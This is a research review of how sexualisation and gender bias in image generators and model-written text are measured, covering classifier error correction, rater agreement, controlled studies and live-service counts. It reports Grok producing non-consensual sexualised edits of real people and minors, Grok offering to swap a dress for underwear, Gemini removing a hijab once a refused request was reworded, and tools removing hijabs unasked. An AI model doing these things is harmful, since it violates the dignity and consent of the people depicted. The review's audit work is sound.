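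The ranking is strong evidence for Latin American women but doesn't show a pattern for women of colour in general, so it supports a narrower claim than the title makes. Among the scores published in detail, the four highest were for women from Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico. But American women scored higher (0.32) than Egyptian women (0.28), and Ethiopian and Japanese women scored slightly lower than British women.

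Two other observations support the Latin American result. Stable Diffusion's own filter blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, which probably lowered those countries' averages. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked through the pictures and found mostly headshots for American and European women but more emphasis on the body for Latin American women.

### How often classifiers flag harmless photographs

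All of these rates could be misleading if the classifier is quicker to flag a woman than a man in an equally harmless picture. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers for this problem. They used two collections of photographs in which people had already labelled the perceived gender. One was Google Conceptual Captions, which comes from web pages, and the other was MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The researchers treated every photograph as safe for work, so they counted every flag as a false positive:

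false positive rate = harmless pictures flagged / all harmless pictures

NSFW-CNN has the same five categories as Laborde's classifier. CLIP-classifier, supplied with the LAION-5B dataset, is a small network that takes CLIP's embedding of a picture as input. CLIP-distance is the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it flags a picture whose embedding is too close to any of 17 undisclosed concepts.

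| Classifier | Women, web photographs | Men, web photographs | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.80% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged only one of 11,685 photographs without people, so its errors were related to the people in the pictures. Heat maps showed that it relied mostly on faces, especially women's. In one picture it focused on a woman's face although the man beside her showed far more skin. Many of the women it flagged were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. It flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity.

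The audit probably overstates the classifier's errors somewhat when the aim is to measure sexualisation, because a web photograph can be safe for work and still show a woman in a sexualised pose. Leu and colleagues mention that some of the flagged pictures had a more explicit tone, so the classifier may have been right about those. This could explain part of the difference between the two collections, but it doesn't explain why the classifier flagged pictures of women eating lunch.

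The audit's figures also don't apply directly to the studies that used Laborde's classifier. Leu and colleagues counted an image as flagged by NSFW-CNN only if its "porn" score was above 0.7. Wolfe and colleagues also counted the "sexy" category, which is broader and probably catches more harmless pictures. Nobody has published that broader measure's false positive rates for women and men on generated portraits.

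### What the errors do to a comparison

Suppose that a generator sexualises exactly 10 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of sexualised pictures of each gender. (This last figure is its sensitivity.) The rate the auditor observes mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

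With CLIP-classifier's error rates on web photographs, the auditor would observe:

women: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.185 = about 25.7%

men: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0066 = about 9.6%

The auditor would report that the generator sexualises women nearly three times as often as men, even though it treats them alike. With NSFW-CNN's error rates, the observed rates would be 10.1 and 9.2 per cent, close to the truth, so the result can depend on which classifier the auditor uses.

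An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the damage. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, solving the equation for the true rate gives:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the women in the example, this is (25.7 − 18.5) / (90 − 18.5), or 10 per cent. The formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, and statisticians have long used it to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for studies that use an AI model as a judge, with the model's error rates estimated from a sample labelled by people.

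The correction works only if the error rates come from pictures like the ones in the audit. CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged 18.5 per cent of women in web photographs but 5.1 per cent in MSCOCO, and generated portraits may differ from both collections. With the MSCOCO rate, the corrected figure for women in the example would be 24 per cent instead of 10.

The auditor also needs separate error rates for women and men. Leu and colleagues found an overall false positive rate of 7.5 per cent on web photographs. Using that single figure to correct the results for both genders would put the women's rate at 22 per cent and the men's at 2.5 per cent, widening the false gap from 16 points to more than 19.

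Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake in comparisons of language models. When the judge's accuracy differed enough between two models, correcting both with the same error rates gave a worse result than not correcting. In one test with biology exam questions, the shared correction ranked the weaker model higher, with high confidence.

Another weakness of the formula is that it divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, which magnifies errors when the two are close. If sensitivity is 60 per cent and the false positive rate is 40 per cent, the difference is 0.2, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the answer. The result can also be negative. An observed rate of 15 per cent with a false positive rate of 18.5 per cent would give about −5 per cent, a sign that at least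 one of the numbers is wrong for those pictures.

Even a good classifier's error rates are only estimates. Suppose the auditor labels 100 harmless pictures of women by hand and finds that the classifier flagged 18. The 95 per cent interval for the false positive rate runs from about 12 to 27 per cent. With an observed rate of 25.7 per cent, the corrected rate could lie anywhere from just below zero to about 18 per cent, before counting any uncertainty about sensitivity. Leu and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity, partly because of the ethical problems of collecting explicit pictures.

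Fiedler got steadier results from a method called PPI++. The researcher labels a random sample from each group by hand and uses those labels to make a first estimate of the group's rate. The classifier's results on the remaining items then refine that estimate, so a poor classifier adds little precision but does less harm to the estimate. For an audit of sexualisation, this means labelling a random sample of the pictures of women and another of the pictures of men.

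### The check against human raters

Wolfe and colleagues anticipated the objection that their classifier might simply flag women more readily. Two of the researchers labelled the 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures for age 18 before seeing the classifier's results. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between raters, was 0.86 for the two people and the classifier together. The classifier also flagged fewer pictures than either person did:

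| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 75% | 9% |
| The other researcher | 88% | 12% |
| Classifier | 47% | 3% |

Ghosh and Caliskan rely on this check to defend their own use of the classifier. But flagging fewer pictures overall doesn't rule out bias against women, because a classifier can miss many sexualised pictures and still wrongly flag harmless ones, mostly of women. A high alpha doesn't rule it out either. Most of the female pictures were sexualised and most of the male ones weren't, so a classifier that responded only to gender would have agreed with the researchers fairly often. If it had randomly flagged 47 per cent of the female pictures and 3 per cent of the male ones, its alpha with the two researchers would have been about 0.50 and 0.55.

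The actual values were 0.79 and 0.73, better than gender alone can explain. Given these values, one researcher must have flagged about 49 of the 50 pictures that the classifier flagged, and the other all 50. By the researchers' standards, the classifier made almost no false positives, which is a stronger defence of it than the one Wolfe and colleagues gave.

The test is still small for women. The researchers judged only 25 and 12 of the pictures of women to be harmless, which left few that the classifier could wrongly flag. Even if it flagged none of the 12, the Wilson interval for its false positive rate would reach 24 per cent, so the check can't rule out a rate as high as the 18.5 per cent that Leu and colleagues found for CLIP-classifier.

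The classifier's misses also made the gap between female and male pictures look smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. The female rate was 44 points above the male rate with the classifier, and 66 and 76 points above it with the researchers' own labels. The classifier's female rate was nearly 16 times its male rate, compared with about 8 and 7 times for the researchers' labels. The comparison of ratios is shaky because the classifier flagged only three male pictures.

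This matters little for VQGAN-CLIP at age 18, because the researchers' labels show a huge gap without the classifier. The other results have less support. VQGAN-CLIP's pictures were often distorted or cartoonish, so checking the classifier on them provides little evidence about how it handles Stable Diffusion's more realistic people, and even less about differences between nationalities. Leu and colleagues found that all three of their classifiers wrongly flagged people with lighter skin more often. For CLIP-classifier on web photographs, the rates were 8.4 per cent for lighter skin and 1.9 per cent for darker skin. If Laborde's classifier has a similar tendency, that could explain part of the low score for Ethiopian women.

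### Newer classifiers

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) applied Laborde's classifier to 26,400 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 and found that it flagged women more often than men. They acknowledge that such classifiers may be biased against women, but when they looked at the pictures themselves, they also saw more bare necks, shoulders and cleavage in the pictures of women from both versions. Human ratings don't always show women as more sexualised, however. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants gave pictures of women from neutral prompts lower NSFW ratings than pictures of men from prompts with positive or negative descriptions.

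Comparing each picture with an earlier version of itself removes some of the classifier's bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method to study reward models, which rate pictures' quality and which developers use to improve generators. The researchers generated each picture, then adjusted its starting noise to raise its score from a reward model called PickScore. They ran a newer NSFW classifier, which grades pictures as neutral, low, medium or high, before and after. The share graded above neutral rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

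If the classifier wrongly flags a woman because of her face, it will probably do so both times, and the error cancels out. More exactly, if the error rates stay the same, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the classifier's sensitivity and its false positive rate. With CLIP-classifier's error rates, that factor would be about 0.71 for women and 0.89 for men, so the comparison would understate the change more for women than for men. The method fails if the adjustment alters the error rates, for example by making faces more glamorous.

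Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured the share of the visible person that was bare skin below the face. PickScore raised this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Bare skin alone is a poor guide to sexualisation, but a classifier that overreacts to women's faces couldn't have produced this result.

Any classifier also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a picture. Raising it reduces false positives but increases misses. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) set the threshold of NudeNet, a common nudity detector, at 0.8 because lower settings produced too many false positives. Software that labels gender involves the same trade-off. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) compared how well seven programs filtered out unclear pictures before labelling the rest. One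 kept every clear picture but let through many unclear ones. Another kept only 19 per cent of the clear ones, so an audit that used it would lose most of its evidence.

### Vision-language models as judges

Many researchers now score images with vision-language models, which take a picture and written instructions as input and answer questions about the picture. These models do well when the question is concrete. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), an automated judge classified each picture by whether it showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 pictures. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.92.

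Sexualisation is harder to judge because the definition depends on words such as "suggestive". *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) tested a judge model on pictures that broke a specific rule and on similar pictures that just stayed within it. Accuracy on the rules about nudity, pose and intimacy ranged from 91 to 99 per cent. The judge was much more accurate with a posture rule that gave a measurable angle than with one that prohibited "suggestive" posture. But a rule about angles leaves out the setting, the framing and what the user requested, so it could flag a picture of a gymnast and miss a sexualised portrait.

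Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three vision-language models compared 60 pairs of pictures and judged which one in each pair expressed a cultural value more strongly. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (kappa 0.55 against 0.30). Yet the kappa between the models' majority vote and the people's was only 0.15, while the best single model reached 0.30. The people called half of the pairs about equal, but the models did so for only 5 of the 60. When the people did prefer one picture, the models chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The task wasn't about sexualisation, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between models as a sign of accuracy, especially when the question is how strongly a picture shows something.

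Human review can show how much an automatic classifier overcounts. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated a picture, to measure how often it produced sexualised pictures of real people without consent. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3 per cent. Human annotators confirmed about 1,500 of these, and the researchers put the true rate at around 3 per cent. Qwen3.5 had wrongly flagged only about 2.4 per cent of the harmless conversations, but these were so much more common that roughly four in ten of its flags were wrong.

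## What recent studies of image generators found

Researchers who doubt their classifiers can ask people to judge the pictures instead. In several recent studies, people labelled or rated pictures that the researchers had generated from their own prompts, which let the researchers control the conditions. Other researchers have counted the pictures that users make on live services such as Grok. Those counts are much larger, but they also depend on what users ask for.

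### How people code pictures

Human coding starts with a codebook, a written list of what to record about each picture and how to settle doubtful cases. For example, coders might record clothing, pose and camera angle separately instead of judging whether a picture seems sexual. They practise on spare pictures, discuss their disagreements and make the rules more precise. Then they work alone, and at least two of them label some of the same pictures so that the researchers can measure how well the coders agree.

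In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026), one researcher recorded whether each portrait showed a woman or a man, and a second independently labelled a fifth of the portraits. The two agreed every time, but gender in a portrait is easier to code than sexualisation.

The percentage of pictures on which two coders agree can also flatter them. Imagine that each coder flags 10 of 100 pictures as sexualised, but only 2 pictures get a flag from both. The coders agree on 84 pictures (those 2 and the 82 that neither flagged), which sounds respectable. But if each had flagged 10 pictures at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

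kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, so the coders barely beat chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of raters and with graded scales, where ratings of 1 and 6 count as a worse disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.8.

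### Why people disagree about what is sexualised

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, agreement between raters on sexualisation fell short of even the lower standard. The researchers generated 5,984 pictures of women, men and non-binary people and had 60 participants rate 1,200 of them, with three raters per picture. All the participants were women aged 20 to 35 who lived in the UK and used social media. One question asked whether the picture contained nudity or was sexualised, on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Alpha was 0.57 for this question, compared with 0.77 for skin tone and 0.67 for age. The abstract describes the raters' agreement as high, which overstates it.

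The raters may have disagreed partly because the question combined nudity with sexualisation. For a stiff, unposed nude, one rater may base the score on the bare skin and another on the lack of anything suggestive. The raters also saw the prompts, many of which described faces and bodies, so they may have differed over how much of each picture the prompt called for.

People also differ in what they consider sexualised. The two researchers who labelled pictures for Wolfe and colleagues flagged noticeably different shares of the female ones. The beauty study's researchers expected such differences, arguing that what people see as sexualised depends on their experience, and they recruited raters partly with online abuse of women in mind. That is a reasonable choice, but the ratings describe what one group of viewers saw. Older men, or women who dress modestly for religious reasons, might judge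 the same images differently.

Random disagreement between raters makes the averages for women and men noisier, but it doesn't favour either gender. A bias that all the raters share is worse, because it can create a false gap even when agreement is high. For example, if every rater treated a bare shoulder as sexual on a woman but ordinary on a man, alpha could be excellent and the comparison still wrong. Researchers can't easily hide the gender of the person in the picture, so the best protection is a codebook with concrete questions and the same rules for everyone.

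### Who appears when the prompt leaves gender open

Weinmann and her colleagues preregistered their study, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. They made 1,344 pictures with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, to reduce the risk that a temporary quirk would affect the results. All the prompts asked for a colour portrait photograph, and three left gender open. For those three, the table gives the percentage of each generator's pictures that showed women. Each percentage is based on 64 pictures.

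| Generator | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |
| All three | 73% | 71% | 23% |

The researchers had predicted that "person" would produce mostly men, but overall it produced mostly women. Adding "warm" made no significant difference, while adding "competent" multiplied the odds of getting a man by nine. With Stable Diffusion XL, adding "competent" reduced the number of women from 56 in 64 pictures to none.

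Weinmann and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the surplus of women. Developers may have overcorrected an earlier bias toward men, or the words "color portrait" may suggest a woman. The study can't separate these explanations, because every prompt contained those words. With 64 pictures per condition, it gives a fairly precise estimate for each prompt, but it tested very few prompts.

Other wording gives the opposite result. Researchers at the University of Toronto asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for pictures of bodies, including athletes' bodies, and coded 300 of them. When they asked for an athlete without specifying sex, 90 per cent of the pictures showed a male body, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body*. Wu and colleagues, using older versions of Stable Diffusion, had found that pictures of a "person" looked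 more like pictures of men than pictures of women. The effect of the word "competent" is good evidence that generators have no single default gender, in which case these results don't conflict.

### How women and men look in controlled studies

In the other half of their study, Weinmann and her colleagues asked the image generators for a man or a woman and measured the portraits with software. Faces took up 13 per cent of the picture for men and 10 per cent for women (effect size d = 0.66). The gap appeared in DALL·E 3 and Midjourney but not in Stable Diffusion XL. This difference in face size is the study's closest link to objectification, because Gray and colleagues found that showing more of a person's body lowered viewers' ratings of their agency.

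Women's heads were also tilted further, at an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for men. The difference was largest in DALL·E 3's portraits and not significant in Midjourney's. The planned comparison of smiles failed because everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's portraits and almost no one did in Midjourney's. The researchers instead measured the curve of the lips and found stronger smiles on women in the two generators that drew smiling people. They chose this measure after seeing the pictures, so its results are weaker evidence than those from the preregistered measures. The study did not measure clothing or sexualised posing.

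The Toronto researchers did code clothing, and found that female bodies were more likely to appear in revealing clothes such as swimsuits, while male bodies were more often shirtless and extremely muscular. The women were also more likely to be young, blonde and facially attractive. The researchers call this pattern gendered sexualisation, but a simple measure of bare skin might not have scored the women higher than the men. Asking for a picture of a body also invites more skin than asking for one of an engineer, so the study is weaker evidence about unrequested sexualisation.

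The beauty study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a generator trained only on pictures labelled safe for work. Each prompt named a gender and described the person in positive, negative or neutral terms. For example, a woman with a straight nose counted as positive, a woman with narrow lips as neutral and a man with a hooked nose as negative. About 56 per cent of the ratings were at the "safe for work" end of the scale, and 22 per cent were in its upper half. The abstract reports this as 22 per cent of images having "explicit content", which overstates what the rating question measured. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the two generators, so there was no sign that F-Lite's filtered training data made its pictures less sexualised.

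The researchers interpret their results as showing that neutral prompts for women led to lower sexualisation ratings than several other conditions, including negative prompts for women (0.47 points lower) and positive prompts for men (0.62 points lower). They conclude that generators sexualise people more when the prompt describes them as unattractive.

However, the direction of these results is doubtful. The researchers used the statistics package statsmodels, which reports the second group's average minus the first's, but they interpreted the differences as the first minus the second. If their table follows the package's convention, neutral prompts for women produced higher ratings than the other conditions, and the conclusion about unattractive features loses its main support.

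Another result in the same table makes a reversal more likely. On the researchers' reading, participants found women from positive prompts more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women from neutral ones, which the paper calls contrary to expectations. The opposite result would be unsurprising. The averages for each group would show which reading is correct. For now, the study is good evidence that gender and wording together affect the ratings, but it can't show which women the generators sexualised most.

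Race matters as well as gender. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, looked for adultification, a documented human tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than white girls. They made 360 pictures with each of four generators, then had 192 annotators in the United States estimate the age of the person shown and rate how revealing the clothing was from 1 to 5. Each picture received six sets of ratings.

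With Meta's generator, annotators thought Black girls looked up to 2.2 years older than white girls and rated their clothing up to 0.27 points more revealing. With Playground v2.5, the gaps reached 3.5 years and 0.77 points. Clothing ratings did not differ significantly by race for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large or FLUX.1-dev. With Stable Diffusion, Black girls looked older than white girls at some prompted ages and younger at others.

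Differences between the generators' pictures explain most of the variation in the gap better than annotator bias does. Annotators could have had the human bias themselves, which would make them unreliable in the same way as a classifier that overreacts to women. But that bias should have produced a similar gap for all four generators, and the gaps differed.

For the two older ages in the prompts, the two generators without a clothing gap produced pictures that were rated as more revealing than those from the other generators. An audit that reported only the gap between groups would have ranked these two as safer, so audits should also report the ratings for each group. Because the prompts were not neutral, neither the gaps nor the ratings measure how the generators respond to neutral prompts.

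| Study | Generators | Pictures | Result for portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinmann and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1, Stable Diffusion XL | 1,344 | Women had smaller faces, stronger smiles and more tilted heads, but only DALL·E 3 showed all three |
| University of Toronto | Midjourney, DALL-E, Stable Diffusion | 300 | Women more often in revealing clothes, men more often shirtless |
| *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, F-Lite | 5,984, of which people rated 1,200 | Ratings varied with gender and wording, in an uncertain direction |
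| Castleman and Korolova | Meta's generator, Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev | 1,440 | Racial gap in clothing ratings for two generators of four |

The table doesn't support a single conclusion about "Stable Diffusion", because the name covers several models and each study measured something different. Castleman and Korolova ran their experiments between November 2024 and April 2025, and Weinmann and her colleagues finished theirs in April 2025. Developers keep changing their generators, so these figures can't replace tests of the systems in use in late 2026. None of the four studies covered video.

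### Why a live service needs a different reading

On a live service, people often ask for sexualised pictures, and the service fulfils some of those requests and refuses others. Let a be the share of requests that ask for a sexualised picture, g the share of those that the service fulfils, and d the share of all other requests that produce a sexualised picture anyway. If the service fulfils every other request, the share of sexualised pictures among those it produces is:

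share = [a × g + (1 − a) × d] / [a × g + (1 − a)]

Here *a* measures demand, *g* depends on the safeguards, and *d* is the default. A controlled study with neutral prompts sets *a* to zero, which leaves only *d*. A count from a live service combines all three, so very different services can produce the same count.

Two services with no safeguards could both produce sexualised pictures for 53 per cent of requests, but for different reasons. On one, users might ask for such pictures in half of all requests, and the service might produce them unasked in 6 per cent of the rest. On the other, users might ask for them in 6 per cent of requests, and the service might produce them unasked in half of the rest.

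The two services would need different remedies, though. Blocking nine in ten of the sexual requests would cut the first service's rate to about 15 per cent, but the second's only to about 50 per cent, because most of its users never asked for anything sexual. The second service would need a different model or a filter on the finished pictures.

### Grok in January 2026

In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, analysed more than 20,000 pictures generated by Grok and 50,000 user requests. Fifty-three per cent of the pictures showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people looked like women. A Google vision model classified 2 per cent of the pictures as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

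Women made up most of the people in minimal attire, but these numbers don't show that Grok was more likely to undress a woman than a man, because that depends on how many women and men appeared in all the pictures. If women had also made up 81 per cent of everyone pictured, the two rates would have been equal. Minimal attire is also a broader category than sexualisation, since it can include an ordinary beach photograph.

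Most of the problem seems to have come from users requesting sexualised images and weak safeguards failing to stop them. Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that in late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could have Grok alter photographs of real people with a simple text request. AI Forensics also blames a lack of guardrails. Grok could also have often sexualised people without being asked, but the published percentages can't separate those images from the ones users requested.

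Counts of Grok's output differ widely because researchers count different things. Fontana and colleagues put the rate of sexualised pictures of real people made without consent at around 3 per cent. WIRED reviewed 500 Grok pictures from 6 to 9 January. In about 5 per cent of them, a user had made Grok remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or put her in such clothing, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). Vergnolle cites a later count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, but this is a total and can't be compared with the percentages.

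On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. If that worked, later counts should show fewer such pictures even if the underlying model is unchanged. A fall would be good news for the people in the photographs, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had become less biased.

Official investigations have taken much longer than the researchers' counts. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January and was still publishing updates on it in October. The European Commission has been investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In early December, Vergnolle described the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce that law. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect at the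 time.

### Forty million pictures on CivitAI

CivitAI is a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Most of the shared models are adapters, small add-ons that let an existing generator reproduce a style, a character or a particular person's face. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 40.6 million pictures and about 231,000 models and adapters. The share of pictures the site rated NSFW rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024.

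The researchers used software to study gender in a sample of 40,636 pictures and found 6.24 women for every man. The site rated 85 per cent of the pictures of women NSFW, compared with 74 per cent of those of men. Here, NSFW means any rating above the mildest, so it covers much more than pornography.

Unlike the Grok percentages, the CivitAI figures can be used to compare how often pictures of women and men were NSFW. There were roughly seven NSFW pictures of women for every one of a man, mostly because users made and posted far more pictures of women overall. A picture of a woman was only about 1.16 times as likely to be NSFW as a picture of a man. Some of that difference may be error, because CivitAI relies partly on automatic classifiers, which can wrongly flag pictures of women more often.

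The sample also misses anything people made but did not post publicly. The site's incentives probably affected what they posted. Users can reward one another with a virtual currency, and Wagner and Cetinic argue that this favours attention-grabbing content. Among models tagged "woman", 21 per cent were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3 per cent of those tagged "man".

Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded standalone models on CivitAI with only the word "woman" or "man", using the same settings and starting noise. The models mostly drew women nude and often drew men in professional clothes. Most of these models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Stable Diffusion XL, which were biased in the same direction but less strongly.

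Because of earlier users' preferences, a person who downloads one of these models and types "woman" is likely to get nudity without asking for it. The test used a single seed, so it doesn't give a reliable rate for any one model, but the same pattern across ten popular models is hard to attribute to chance.

Safeguards on one site have limited reach when people can download the models. About 15 per cent of the adapters on CivitAI imitated real people. The site later banned such content, but investigators found that users had moved roughly 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. A drop in the number of such models on one platform may therefore mean only that users have gone elsewhere. *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* (International Business Times UK, July 2026) reported on an AI Forensics investigation into the misuse of image-editing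 models on Hugging Face.

### What counts as exposure

For a woman who wears a hijab, uncovered hair can be exposure, but the terms "minimal attire" and "revealing clothing" suggest that exposure means bare skin on the body. In October 2026 the Guardian tested how four chatbots handled this difference, after a French politician posted an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman without her hijab and long-sleeved dress (Young, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, 2026).

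The Guardian asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused at first but complied after the newspaper reworded the request. Claude, which had no image-editing feature, said it wouldn't make the change. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, both refused.

When asked about the difference between removing a dress and removing a hijab, ChatGPT said that removing a dress "would expose the person's body", while a hijab is a head covering. It later accepted that showing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab could violate her privacy or religious practice. Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change" and offered to replace the dress with underwear. The refusals are consistent with a rule against nudity, but the models' explanations may not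 describe what actually caused them.

The test is too small to give rates, since chatbots can respond differently to the same request. But it shows that a safeguard can work as intended and still protect some women's idea of modesty better than others'. The behaviour wasn't specific to Islam, since ChatGPT and Gemini also removed a nun's habit and a Sikh man's turban, although Gemini initially refused to remove the turban.

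X's restriction in January had a similar limit. It covered edits of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", so it left out pictures that uncover only a woman's hair. The two harms can also occur together. In November 2026 the founder of Muslim Girl sued xAI, Grok's developer, over sexual deepfakes that removed her hijab, according to a post quoted in *xA deepfakes* (GRB, 2026).

Researchers face the same choice when they write a codebook. If coders record only bare arms, legs and torsos, the edited hijab picture would get the same score as the original. Coders would catch the change if they judged whether the edit removed clothing that the person wears for modesty, but they would need to know what the clothing means to her. Neither approach is neutral, so a study should publish its coding rules along with its rates. Removing a hijab isn't necessarily sexualisation, so it could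 be counted in a separate category.

Image tools can remove a woman's hijab even when the user hasn't asked for it. *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn from a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a test of 25 paid image and headshot tools on photographs of women in hijabs. Twenty-two of the tools replaced the hijab with generated hair. The other three were inconsistent and sometimes left a distorted or partial head covering. A rule that blocks requests to remove a hijab wouldn't help a customer who uploaded her photograph to get a professional portrait.

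## Measuring gendered and sexualised description in text

A story has no bare skin to measure and no camera angle to code. If it objectifies its heroine, it does so through its choice of words and through who acts in each sentence. Suppose a model writes two stories about a mayor at a public meeting, and the requests differ only in the mayor's gender. The stories contain these sentences:

- The mayor smoothed her silk dress as the crowd admired her.
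- The mayor opened his folder and answered the crowd.

Most readers would immediately notice the difference in how a story describes women and men. To measure it across thousands of stories, researchers use methods that range from counting words to asking another language model to assess the text.

### Counting words

The simplest method is to count how often words from a list on one theme, such as appearance, occur in a text. If the list includes "silk" and "dress", there are two matches in the first sentence's 11 words and none in the second's 9. Anyone can check such a count, but it ignores context. It would also include "dress" in "The mayor repealed the dress code", and it would probably miss "admired", the word that presents the woman as something to look at.

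An odds ratio doesn't need a list. The researcher compares each word's odds of occurring in text about women with its odds in text about men:

odds ratio = [a / (A − a)] / [b / (B − b)]

Here the word occurs a times among A words about women and b times among B words about men. If "dress" occurs 60 times in 100,000 words about women and 15 times in 100,000 words about men, the ratio is about 4. The mayors' two sentences are far too short for this method. "Dress" doesn't occur in the second, so the formula would divide by zero.

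A ranking of thousands of words will contain some differences due to chance, and it's easy to read a stereotype into them afterwards. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) lists typical words from messages that three models wrote for women and men. "Warm" and "beautiful" for women fit a familiar stereotype, but the study also counts "positive" and "iconic" as stereotypical for men, which is much less obvious.

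### Who acts and who gets looked at

Semantic role labelling analyses grammar rather than vocabulary. For each verb, a program identifies the agent, who performs the action, and the patient, who undergoes it. The woman mayor is the agent of "smoothed" and the patient of "admired", while the man is only an agent.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a measure of objectification for their study of novels:

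agency bias = (share of mentions of men that are agents / share of mentions of women that are agents) − 1

If "her" and "his" before a noun are not counted, the first sentence mentions the woman twice, once as an agent, and the second mentions the man once, as an agent. The agency bias is 1 / 0.5 − 1 = 1, which means the man is twice as likely as the woman to be an agent when mentioned. A score of 0 would mean no difference, and a negative score would mean that women were agents more often.

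The measure counts the woman as an agent when she smooths her dress, just as it counts the man as an agent when he answers the crowd. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which female agents more often started events involving family, appearance and sexuality, while male agents more often started events involving work and violence. The agency bias could be zero even when this difference is present.

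Their second measure, appearance bias, uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. The researchers started with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and news articles, then trained them further on a single novel. They compared about 1,000 appearance words with female and male words, using cosine similarity to measure closeness:

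s(a) = closeness of appearance word a to the female words − its closeness to the male words

association = average of s(a) / standard deviation of s(a)

appearance bias = association after training on the novel − association before

The subtraction removes the bias the embeddings already had, leaving what the novel added. Two sentences about mayors would barely change the embeddings, so an auditor would have to pool many generated stories. Luo and colleagues suggested using their measures on generated text but left that for later work.

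They applied both measures to 79 popular novels, mostly from 1840 to 1940. An asterisk marks an average that differs significantly from zero.

| Novels | Number | Agency bias | Appearance bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 0.067* | 0.176* |
| By men | 54 | 0.090* | 0.164* |
| By women | 23 | 0.014 | 0.185 |
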